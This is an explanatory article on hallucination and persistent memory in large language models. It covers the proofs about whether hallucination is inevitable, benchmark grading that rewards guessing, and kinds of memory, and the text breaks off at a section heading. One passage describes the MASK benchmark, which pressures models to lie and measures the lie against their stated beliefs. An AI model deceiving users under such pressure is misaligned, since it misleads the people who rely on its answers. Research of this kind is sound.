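# Hallucination and persistent memory in large language models, and forecasts of their solution by 2030

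## What do hallucination and persistent memory mean, and what would count as solving them?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Such models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and many systems that write software, search documents or carry out office tasks. From the start, they have stated falsehoods in the same fluent prose as facts, which researchers call hallucination, and have retained little of what they encounter after training. Both weaknesses limit the work that people can safely give them. Researchers disagree on whether either weakness is inherent to the technology, and forecasters on whether engineers will have removed it by 2030, partly because "hallucination", "memory", "fundamental" and "solved" each have several meanings in the literature.

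### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer of *n* tokens is the product of the steps:

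P(w₁ … wₙ | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

No step in this procedure checks the answer against the world. The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Data flow through layers of connected nodes, each weight gives the strength of one connection, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and produces a "base model". Post-training then refines that model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. After a model is released, its weights normally stay fixed until the next update.

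Language models are less reliable on rare facts because their weights do not store facts the way a database stores entries. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears many times in the training text.

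The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens. It holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied and the model's own unfinished answer. A model can quote a contract that was not in its training data if the contract is in the window. When the session ends, the model loses this text, and its weights are the same as before.

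### Errors about the world, errors about a source, and lies

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or fabricated, or that the source it was given does not support. These two kinds of error need different tests.

A factual error is a claim that doesn't match the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a claim that the "Parisian Tiger" died out in 1885, when no such animal existed. A source error is a claim that doesn't match the text in the context window. In the taxonomy's example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the model's summary says the agency rejected it. An answer can contain one kind of error without the other. If the article had given the wrong year, a summary that repeated it would match the source but be factually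 wrong, and one that corrected it without saying so would be true but unsupported by the source. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) likewise notes that output a source neither supports nor contradicts may still be correct, though the reader cannot verify it from that source.

Much of the literature labels these errors "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but the meanings of those terms have changed. Huang and colleagues, in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), report the older usage, in which intrinsic errors conflict with the source and extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it, and propose "factuality" and "faithfulness" instead. Bang and colleagues kept the old words in their benchmark, *HalluLens* (2025), but defined "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the training data, so an answer that is wrong only because the world has since changed does not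 count as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues apply "extrinsic" to contradictions of the training data or of external reality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces these shifts and separates hallucination from factuality. If a model names a head of government who left office after its training ended, some tests would therefore count a hallucination and others would not. This makes error rates from two benchmarks hard to compare without checking what each one counts.

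Deception is a separate problem from hallucination, and stopping a model from guessing would not stop it from deceiving. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) adopts a standard definition of lying, in which the speaker believes a statement is false and intends the listener to accept it as true. The benchmark asks a model a neutral question to find out what it "believes", then raises the same matter under a prompt that pressures it to deceive. It measures honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. A model that gives the same wrong date both times is inaccurate but not dishonest. The method requires a stable belief, which the benchmark includes checks for. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what,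 if anything, a model assesses as true. DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays look like such a case. If the model gives a new date on each attempt, it probably has no belief for the answer to contradict, so "guess" describes the answer better than "lie".

### Three things called memory

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in people and machines, classifies the memory of language models by where it is held: in the weights, in the context window, or in storage outside the network. An assistant uses its weights to name the capital of Peru. It uses the context window to say what the third clause of a pasted contract requires. It can follow in October a formatting rule that the user gave in March only if the rule was kept between sessions, for example in storage outside the network.

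Persistent memory means keeping and using information across sessions or over long interactions, by any method. A common one is to keep notes in a file or database and use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches stored documents and places them in the context window before the model answers. A larger context window is not a substitute for persistent memory, because a window of any size starts each session without the user's history unless another component supplies it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to more than 200,000. It notes that this growth enlarges working memory but does not provide storage across sessions, selective retrieval from months of history, or a way to delete information that should be removed.

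*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests general intelligence across ten abilities worth ten points each, and scores working memory, long-term storage and retrieval from long-term memory separately. It classes hallucination under retrieval, as a failure to recall stored information precisely. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 2 on working memory and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 4, but both scored 0 on storage and 4 on retrieval. The total score rose from 27 for GPT-4 to 57 for GPT-5, and none of the gain came from storage or retrieval.

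### Remembering a client and learning the client's work

Suppose an accountant's AI assistant stores a note that a client wants figures in euros and letters of at most one page. Every later session starts with the note in the context window, and every letter follows it. The assistant has persistent memory. Suppose also that it misreads the client's lease agreements in January, the accountant corrects it, and it misreads a new lease in the same way in December. It has not improved at the work. It lacks continual learning, which is the ability to gain lasting knowledge or skill after the initial training without losing what it already knew.

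*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes learning from memory in a similar way. A system fails at learning if it cannot take in a new fact, however well it recalls old ones, and fails at memory if it takes in the fact but later loses it. The framework also separates semantic memory (general facts), episodic memory (particular events) and procedural memory (how to do things). The assistant in the example has a little episodic memory about its client and has added nothing to its procedural memory.

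Persistent memory and continual learning overlap, because an agent can improve by storing text while its weights stay unchanged. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a software agent that repaired code over 12 rounds in which families of similar tasks recurred. The agent wrote down instructions that had helped, tested them by running code, and reused them. When it retrieved instructions only for the family of tasks that had produced them, its average performance over 27 runs was 0.055 higher than that of an agent that never updated its memory, and 0.063 higher than that of an agent that applied one common memory to every task. The common memory therefore did slightly worse than no updating at all, which shows that stored text can do harm when the agent applies it to the wrong tasks. The study covers a single kind of work, and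 the differences are small.

### "Fundamental" for which system?

A limit is fundamental if no improvement within a stated class of systems can remove it. An engineering limit is one of cost, reliability or integration, which developers can reduce without changing the class. Calling a limit "fundamental" is therefore meaningless unless the class is named. For example, a model that relies only on its training data cannot reliably give the birthday of a private citizen who doesn't appear in that data, but a system that can also search outside records might find it.

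- *A bare model*, with its weights and a context window and nothing else, can hit the right date only by luck, about once in 365 tries. Better training on the same data would not help, so for this class the limit is fundamental.
- *A model with tools* can search a public register. What remains are questions of access, cost and search quality, which are engineering limits.
- *Any computable system*, meaning anything a computer program could do, still cannot supply a date that nobody recorded. Some questions defeat this class for mathematical reasons as well: Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

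In all three classes, the system can also abstain, for instance by saying that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial machine that never hallucinates. It combines a database of fixed questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. A claim that hallucination is inevitable must therefore specify both which systems it covers and which questions they must answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) uses its subtitle to call hallucination "an innate limitation" of large language models. Kalai and colleagues cite that paper among those that claim inevitability, and reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

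People also misjudge which limits apply to a whole class of models. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The error looked structural because such models receive the word as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. But DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D without any outside tool.

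The class of system being judged matters even more for memory. A bare model with frozen weights keeps nothing after a session by definition, so no forecast is needed. If developers attach a file of notes, the open questions are what to write down and when to retrieve it. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, including built-in tools, because companies rarely disclose the parts and users never use the model on its own. They acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

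### Four standards of "solved"

The strictest standard is that the system makes no errors. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly weaker one, reporting that most experts think general-purpose AI cannot yet produce text free of false statements "with very high reliability". A more lenient standard is that the system makes fewer errors than a competent professional doing the same task with the same tools.

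Another standard allows errors if the system reliably flags them, by abstaining or by marking doubtful answers. This depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule to encourage it. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The expected score from answering is then p − 9(1−p), where p is the probability that the model is right, and this is positive only when p exceeds 0.9.

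The last standard is that errors no longer limit use. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a version of this standard when it defines a "serious limitation" as one that still constrains the economic value or real-world impact of the best AI systems.

A hypothetical error rate shows how far the verdicts diverge. If a system gives one false answer in every 100 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in n queries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for 10 queries, 63% for 100 and more than 99.99% for 1,000. The example also assumes that a professional errs 3 times in 100, and that the system flags 95% of its false answers but also wrongly flags 5% of its correct ones.

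| Standard | One person, 10 queries | A service, 1 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | Not met, though nine users in ten would see no error | Not met: about 10,000 false answers |
| Fewer errors than a professional | Met, but 10 queries are too few to show it | Met: 10,000 against 30,000 |
| Errors reliably flagged | Nearly always met in practice | Doubtful: 500 false answers pass unflagged, and 59,000 flags need checking |
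| Errors no longer limit use | Met for a first draft that the user rereads | Depends on the cost of each error |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flags, about 16%, mark a real error, so the flagging standard can fail through wasted checking as well as missed errors. For the last row, suppose each answer saves 5 euros of labour. If a false answer costs 100 euros to repair, errors cost an average of 1 euro per query and the service is worth running. If the repair costs 1,000 euros, that average rises to 10 euros, which is more than the answer saves, so the service is not worth running. Errors matter even more in long chains of work. An agent that needs 100 correct steps in a row, with no chance to repair a slip, would finish only 37% of its tasks. Real errors are also less independent than the formula assumes, since thousands of people who ask the same question may all receive the same false answer.

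The same standards apply to memory, with lapses in place of false statements. An assistant might never lose a client's instruction, lose fewer than a good secretary would, say so when it has no record, or lapse so rarely that nobody hesitates to rely on it. The strictest standard must allow for some forgetting. Burnell and colleagues list forgetting among the abilities of a good memory, because outdated or wrong entries interfere with retrieval. An assistant that kept every instruction forever would fail a client who switches from euros to dollars and wants the old note removed.

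## Do the mathematical proofs show that language models must hallucinate?

None of the best-known theorems shows that every language model must hallucinate. Each applies only to models trained in a certain way, to a certain range of questions, or to models that have to answer. Some use statistics to derive an error rate for rare facts. Others use the theory of computation and show only that a model will get some possible questions wrong. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has also argued that small errors compound until any long answer goes wrong, but that depends on whether later steps can correct earlier ones.

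### Facts that appear once in the training text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. The paper's example is a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a named restaurant. The statement that 572 is less than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule behind it. The proof assumes ideal conditions. The training documents are independent samples from a fixed distribution, each contains at most one arbitrary fact, and none contains a falsehood. The model then generates documents without a prompt.

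Predicting the error rate requires an estimate of how much the training text leaves out. Alan Turing devised a method for this, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next sample will be something new roughly equals the share of past samples that occurred exactly once. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to an unlogged species is about 20%. This is because a sighting taken out of the log and treated as the next one would be new only if its species appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 20 of the 100 sightings.

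The proof also needs calibration, which here means that the model gives pieces of information the same probability, on average, as they have in ordinary text. If 20% of all lunch posts report a lunch that the training data lacks, a calibrated model must devote about 20% of its own posts to lunches it has not read about. It cannot tell which of those lunches took place. For every true one there are vast numbers of plausible false ones, so almost all of these posts will be false. Kalai and Vempala turn this reasoning into a bound that holds with at least 99% probability over training sets:

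hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and the facts have many false alternatives. The bound also assumes that the unread statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

The theorem's predictions depend on the kind of fact. In Kalai and Vempala's hypothetical example, half of all posts about lunch report something mentioned nowhere else, so a calibrated model would invent about half of its lunch posts. Titles of books and articles usually appear in many places, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model to invent them. Yet invented references were among the most notorious errors of the time, and lawyers had paid a $5,000 fine for filing made-up cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that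 such errors may have other causes, such as limited model capacity, and that different designs may reduce them. They also see no statistical reason for a model to make errors about a source in its context window, since checking its output against the source can filter them out.

A follow-up, *Innovation* (2026), points out that in this framework a statement counts as true only if it appears in the documents. A model that learned from a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates, by this definition, whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The bound therefore applies to falsehoods only if the full body of text contains every true statement of the relevant kind.

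### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that receive prompts and may reply "I don't know". They did so by relating the task of writing to the easier-looking task of judging. In a test they call Is-It-Valid, half of the items are valid examples from the training data and half are errors picked at random, and a classifier must say which is which. Any language model can serve as the classifier. One computes the probability that the model gives to an item and answers "valid" if this exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. In the version without prompts, the model's rate of error in writing then satisfies

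err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

where err_IIV is the share of test items that the model misjudges, |V| is the number of valid strings, and δ measures miscalibration. More exactly, δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to strings above the threshold and the total probability that those strings have in the training distribution.

The proof deals separately with the two ways of misjudging an item:

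- *The model accepts an error as valid.* Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. But the model accepted it because it writes that string with a probability above 1/|E|, so the error weighs at least twice as much in the model's writing as in the test.
- *The model rejects a valid string.* Such strings have some total probability in real text, and a calibrated model has to place the same total probability below the threshold. Each valid string there can absorb at most 1/|E|, so all of them together absorb at most |V|/|E|. The remaining probability falls on errors.

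A model can't tell a person's correct birthday from the 364 wrong dates if the birthday isn't in its training text, because no pattern connects names to dates. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 800 mentions spread over 50 celebrities and 200 mentions of people who each appear once. The rate is 20%, although 200 of the 250 people, or 80%, appear only once. The model could still be right about all 200, because it may have memorised their birthdays. As with the birds, their number gives an estimate of how often a question of the same kind will be about someone the text never mentions. A user who asks mainly about obscure people would see an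 error rate above 20%.

The full theorem subtracts some small terms. With 364 wrong dates, one of them is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. Another is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, or about 1.5 points for 100 million examples. The guaranteed minimum error rate in the birthday example is then about 18%, minus a term for the model's miscalibration. The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has read and picks a random date for everyone else, and its error rate is hardly above the share of facts seen once.

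The same inequality covers errors that come from a poor model rather than from missing facts. Trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s, predict each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. More training data would not help a trigram model here, but a model with a longer context window can use the pronoun at the start of the sentence.

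### Why the bound applies to base models

The bound is meaningful only when δ is small, so the argument needs a reason to expect the model to be calibrated. Pre-training minimises cross-entropy, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. If a model gives too much total probability to the strings above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down a little and the rest up would lower the penalty. Once training has reached a minimum, no such improvement is possible, so δ is close to zero.

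Post-training has other aims and may move the model away from this minimum. The inequality also implies that a model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues accept this, which is why they hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their trivial machine, which answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know", never states a falsehood. But it is badly calibrated as a model of human text, because people seldom reply "I don't know" to nearly everything. Kalai and Vempala had already cautioned in 2023 against taking their theorem to mean that hallucination is inevitable. They expected post-training to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration.

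The calibration lost here is the model's match with the training text. A model could lose much of that and still have confidence that matches its accuracy, which is what a user cares about. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which both papers reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. Kalai and Vempala add that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the kind in their theorem, so the charts illustrate the trade-off but don't confirm it.

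Some readers have nonetheless taken the 2025 paper as proof that hallucination is permanent. *LLMs will hallucinate forever* (Parra Moyano, 2025), an article for executives from the business school IMD, presents it as confirmation that hallucination is a fundamental feature and not a bug. Parra Moyano supports this with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that a model that meets such a gap has to invent something. But the article also grants that a system can say "I don't know" and remain consistent, and it mentions that OpenAI's newest model abstained far more often than earlier ones. If a model can abstain, Gödel's theorems do not force it to state a falsehood.

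### Why guessing pays on most tests

Even if post-training can remove hallucinations, many survive it. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade their models. Most benchmarks award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average.

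Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions and both answer 600 correctly. On the other 400, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 40 right. The model that guesses scores 640 against 600 and ranks higher on the leaderboard, although it gave 360 false answers and the other gave none.

The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, with its penalty of t/(1−t) for a wrong answer, reverses this order. If p is the probability that the model's answer is right, the expected score from answering is

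p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points from answering. A model that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so it does better to abstain. The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 would put the break-even point at two thirds. With a penalty of 3, the model that abstains still scores 600 in the test of 1,000 questions, while the model that guesses falls to 640 − 1,080 = −440.

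Some national examinations, such as India's JEE, penalize wrong answers or have done so in the past, as have earlier tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state the confidence threshold, including in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A single model could then adjust its caution to each question. When the threshold is unstated, a cautious model does better under some thresholds and one that guesses more freely does better under others, so no model is best overall. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers on a ten-point scale, but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

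This part of the paper describes an incentive, using mathematics that the paper acknowledges is trivial. The mathematics shows which behaviour earns the most points, but not how strongly the points affect any particular model. The incentive remains when a model can search the web, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Developers could remove the incentive by changing how they grade, so on this account the hallucinations that survive post-training are an engineering limit. Overcoming it would require many organisations to agree to change their tests.

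### A truth built to contradict every model

Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli reach a much broader conclusion in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define a formal world in which a "ground truth" function assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from the function's on at least one input. Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

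The steps are as follows. List all the models in some class, counting each stage of training as a separate model. List all possible questions. Now define the truth so that it differs from the first model's answer to the first question, from the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the construction might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
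|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **no** |
| Truth, as constructed | no | yes | yes |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, even if the list is infinite. A small change to the argument makes every model wrong infinitely often. If the correct answer to each question is defined to differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, each model is wrong about every question from its place on the list onward. These correct answers are computable if a program can generate the list of models. Xu and colleagues also prove that for any single computable model, there is a computable set of correct answers on which it fails. A model therefore cannot eliminate all hallucination by checking its own work, and neither can a group of models by voting, because the group is also a program.

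The proof is valid and covers every architecture and training method, but it doesn't settle whether the truth it constructs resembles anything people ask about. Xu and colleagues define that truth to contradict the models' answers, whereas the capital of Peru doesn't depend on what any model outputs. They argue that the result carries over to the real world because the formal world is part of it. The result shows that no model could be right under every possible truth, but it doesn't show how often models are wrong under the actual one.

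They do list some natural problems that are too hard for existing models, which all run in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length). One is to list every string of n letters over a two-letter alphabet. For n = 40, the list has about 1.1 trillion entries. But their definition counts any mismatch with the correct answer as a hallucination, so a model that stopped early and said so would still fail, although in ordinary usage its answer would be called incomplete.

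A model may abstain from any number of questions, but once it answers one that its training data did not settle, the paper's construction can make that answer false in some formal world. Xu and colleagues state that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to a model with outside sources of knowledge, because such a model gets information about the truth from more than its training examples. They call this a potentially effective remedy, but say that how widely it would work in practice is an open question.

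### Infinitely many errors that users almost never meet

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) base their reply to Xu and colleagues on this point in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suppose that users ask question 1 with probability 1/2, question 2 with probability 1/4, question 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 21 onwards fails on infinitely many questions, but users ask one of them only about once in a million queries.

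Suzuki and colleagues prove a stronger form of the diagonal result, in which there is a single set of correct answers for which every computable model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. In the same setting, they also prove that a suitable training method, given enough correct training data, can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed.

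Their proof uses a deliberately crude method called the Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in the training data and returns a blank for anything else. Very long questions are rare, so one can choose a length that nearly all questions fall below. There are only finitely many questions up to that length, so with enough training data, nearly all the questions users are likely to ask will have appeared in it. Blanks count as failures wherever a blank is not an acceptable answer.

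The amount of training data the theorem requires grows exponentially with the length of the questions. For an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, and questions of up to 20 characters, the formula gives more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this, and show that no method could do much better without assumptions about language, since in their setting the answer to one question may be unrelated to the answer to any other. They also assume that the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions, and that every training answer is acceptable. The theorem therefore does not imply that real models will reach a negligible hallucination rate. It does imply that if a deployed model hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its algorithm, not the diagonal argument.

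This result is also compatible with Kalai and Vempala's bound on rare facts. As the training data grow to cover nearly everything that users ask, the share of facts seen exactly once falls towards zero, and the bound falls with it. Real training sets are far from covering facts such as private birthdays or what other people ate for lunch. In practice, the bound is more informative than this result because it quantifies that gap.

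Suzuki and colleagues also respond to arguments that cite Gödel. Mathematicians know that the usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. If a model is asked whether the hypothesis is true, the acceptable answer is that the axioms do not settle it.

### Further theorems on computation, storage and data

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) combines several such arguments and concludes that hallucination is intrinsic to any system that learns to answer open-ended questions. It restates the diagonal theorems, but its proof that each model fails infinitely often contains a slip. The proof chooses which model to contradict on question k by taking the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. The construction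 of Xu and colleagues does prove that each model fails infinitely often.

Their theorem on the halting problem concerns a question that programmers really ask, which is whether a given program will eventually stop. If a computable model answered yes or no for every program and was wrong about only finitely many, one could correct those errors with a lookup table and so decide the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Any such model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. But the theorem allows only the answers yes and no. A model that may also say "I can't tell" can avoid every error, though it must abstain on infinitely many programs.

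Another of their results is that some tables of facts will not fit in a model of fixed size, because the model has a finite description and there are far more possible tables than descriptions of that length. This is correct, but for many kinds of fact the limit is far from being reached. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, so the birthdays of eight billion people come to about 68 billion bits. A model with 600 billion weights would have room for them even if each weight held only one bit, leaving aside the names needed to look them up. Such a model fails on a private citizen's birthday mainly because the date was not in its training text.

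Mohsin and colleagues also estimate how much data a model needs to learn arbitrary facts. For m independent yes-or-no facts, an error rate of at most ε and a confidence of 1 − δ (where δ is the permitted chance of failure), they state that the number of examples must be at least proportional to (m/ε²) × log(m/δ). With a million facts, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is on the order of 170 billion. This looks far too high for clean data. One true statement is enough to learn a yes-or-no fact, so if all the facts come up equally often, about m × ln(m/δ) examples, or roughly 17 million, are enough to see every one of them. The printed proof treats a standard formula for how many examples are sufficient as a formula for how many are necessary. It is still true that a model cannot work out arbitrary facts from other facts and has to read each one somewhere.

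The paper then turns to the quality of training data, citing estimates that 2–3% of the factual claims in common web collections are demonstrably false. It derives from them a minimum hallucination rate that even unlimited data would not remove. This follows only if a model reproduces falsehoods in proportion to how often they appear in its training data. Suzuki and colleagues note that their own positive result essentially holds despite errors in the data, as long as the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. A false date that appears once among fifty correct ones need not mislead a model, though a falsehood that appears more often than the truth is a more serious problem. Mohsin and colleagues also cite evidence on rare subjects, which fits the statistical theorems better. GPT-4's statements about people whose Wikipedia pages have very few readers were correct less than 40%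 of the time, compared with more than 90% for very popular subjects.

### Do errors compound?

LeCun's argument applies to long answers on any subject. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), he lets e be the probability that any generated token leaves the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He argues that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem, and that a solution would need models that do not generate text token by token. In September 2025 he told a seminar at New York University that token-by-token models "are doomed" and cannot be made factual, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

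The arithmetic is right, and it is the same as for the agent that is 99% reliable at each step but finishes only 37% of its 100-step tasks. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in actual systems are independent and impossible to undo, as the argument assumes. LeCun himself conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

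An average reliability of 99% per step is compatible with any success rate from 0% to 99% over 100 steps, depending on how the errors are spread across runs. If one run in 100 goes wrong at every step and the others are flawless, 99% of runs succeed. If every run contains exactly one error, at a random step, none succeed. Each step fails 1% of the time on average in both cases. The figure of 37% assumes that errors at different steps are independent.

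Measurements suggest that errors in language models are dependent, though the dependence does not always help. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites evidence that error rates fall at certain points in a sequence, which does not fit a constant e. It also argues, less convincingly, that independent errors could not explain why taking the most common of several sampled answers improves accuracy. If 37% of runs reach the right answer and the failures scatter over many different wrong ones, the right answer will still be the most common, whether or not the errors within a run are independent.

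By contrast, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured models on repetitive tasks with a single correct output. It found correlated errors that can accumulate faster than LeCun's formula implies, so that accuracy falls sharply once the output is long enough. Dividing the work into shorter pieces resets the accumulation. An earlier study of arithmetic, *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), suggests one mechanism. The models it tested predicted the last digit of a product better when given the correct earlier digits than when they had generated those digits themselves. A model that has written wrong digits may treat the text as an incorrect calculation and continue it with more wrong digits.

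The assumption that nothing can undo an error matters even more. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) formalizes the argument by measuring the distance between the model's output and the correct output, and assuming that further text never reduces that distance. By this measure, a model that writes a wrong year and corrects it in the next sentence gains nothing from the correction. But a correction does help a user who reads to the end, or software that only has to pass its tests. The table below is based on a 1% error rate per step, independent errors, and a checker that finds and repairs some of them.

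| Errors repaired | Error rate left per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

Repair increases the length at which errors ruin a task by a factor of ten in each row, but the exponential remains, since any fixed error rate will ruin a long enough task. For any given length of work, the limit is an engineering one that depends on how good the checks are. Generating text one token at a time adds no errors of its own, leaving aside limits on computation, because, as Kalai and Vempala point out, any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities.

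### What the results rule out for each class of system

The theorems have different implications for a model that must answer every question on its own, a model that may decline to answer, and a model that can also use tools such as search, a database or a program that checks its work.

| Result | Bare model that must answer | Model that may abstain | Model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Rules out correct answers, except by luck, on arbitrary facts missing from the training text | Rules out avoiding errors while staying calibrated to that text; a post-trained model can decline instead | Rules out little where a search finds the fact; where it finds nothing, the model must still guess or abstain |
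| Diagonal argument | Rules out being right under every computable truth | Rules out a guarantee for the unseen questions that it chooses to answer | Does not apply where a tool supplies facts about the truth; a calculator alone leaves the argument intact |
| Halting problem | Rules out a correct yes or no for every program | Rules out only full coverage | Rules out full coverage here too, since no tool that is itself a program can decide every case |
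| Fixed storage | Rules out holding unlimited arbitrary facts | Allows "I don't know" for whatever does not fit | Rules out little, because outside storage can grow |
| Compounding errors | Rules out reliable answers of unlimited length, if the error rate per step stays fixed and nothing repairs errors | Allows the model to stop at a doubtful step and leave the work unfinished | Allows checks and repairs, which extend the reliable length |

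A model can avoid most of these results by abstaining, but it then gives fewer useful answers. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that answers only when it is certain will withhold many correct answers. The threshold t sets this trade-off. A developer who chooses t = 0.75 treats one false answer as cancelling out three correct ones.

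## How far has hallucination fallen, and by what means?

When answering short factual questions without outside help, the best models of autumn 2026 give far fewer wrong answers than the best models of a year earlier. Some developers achieved this mainly with models that answer more questions correctly, and others with models that more often decline to answer. The measured drop varies because testers divide the number of errors by different totals.

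### What each rate is a share of

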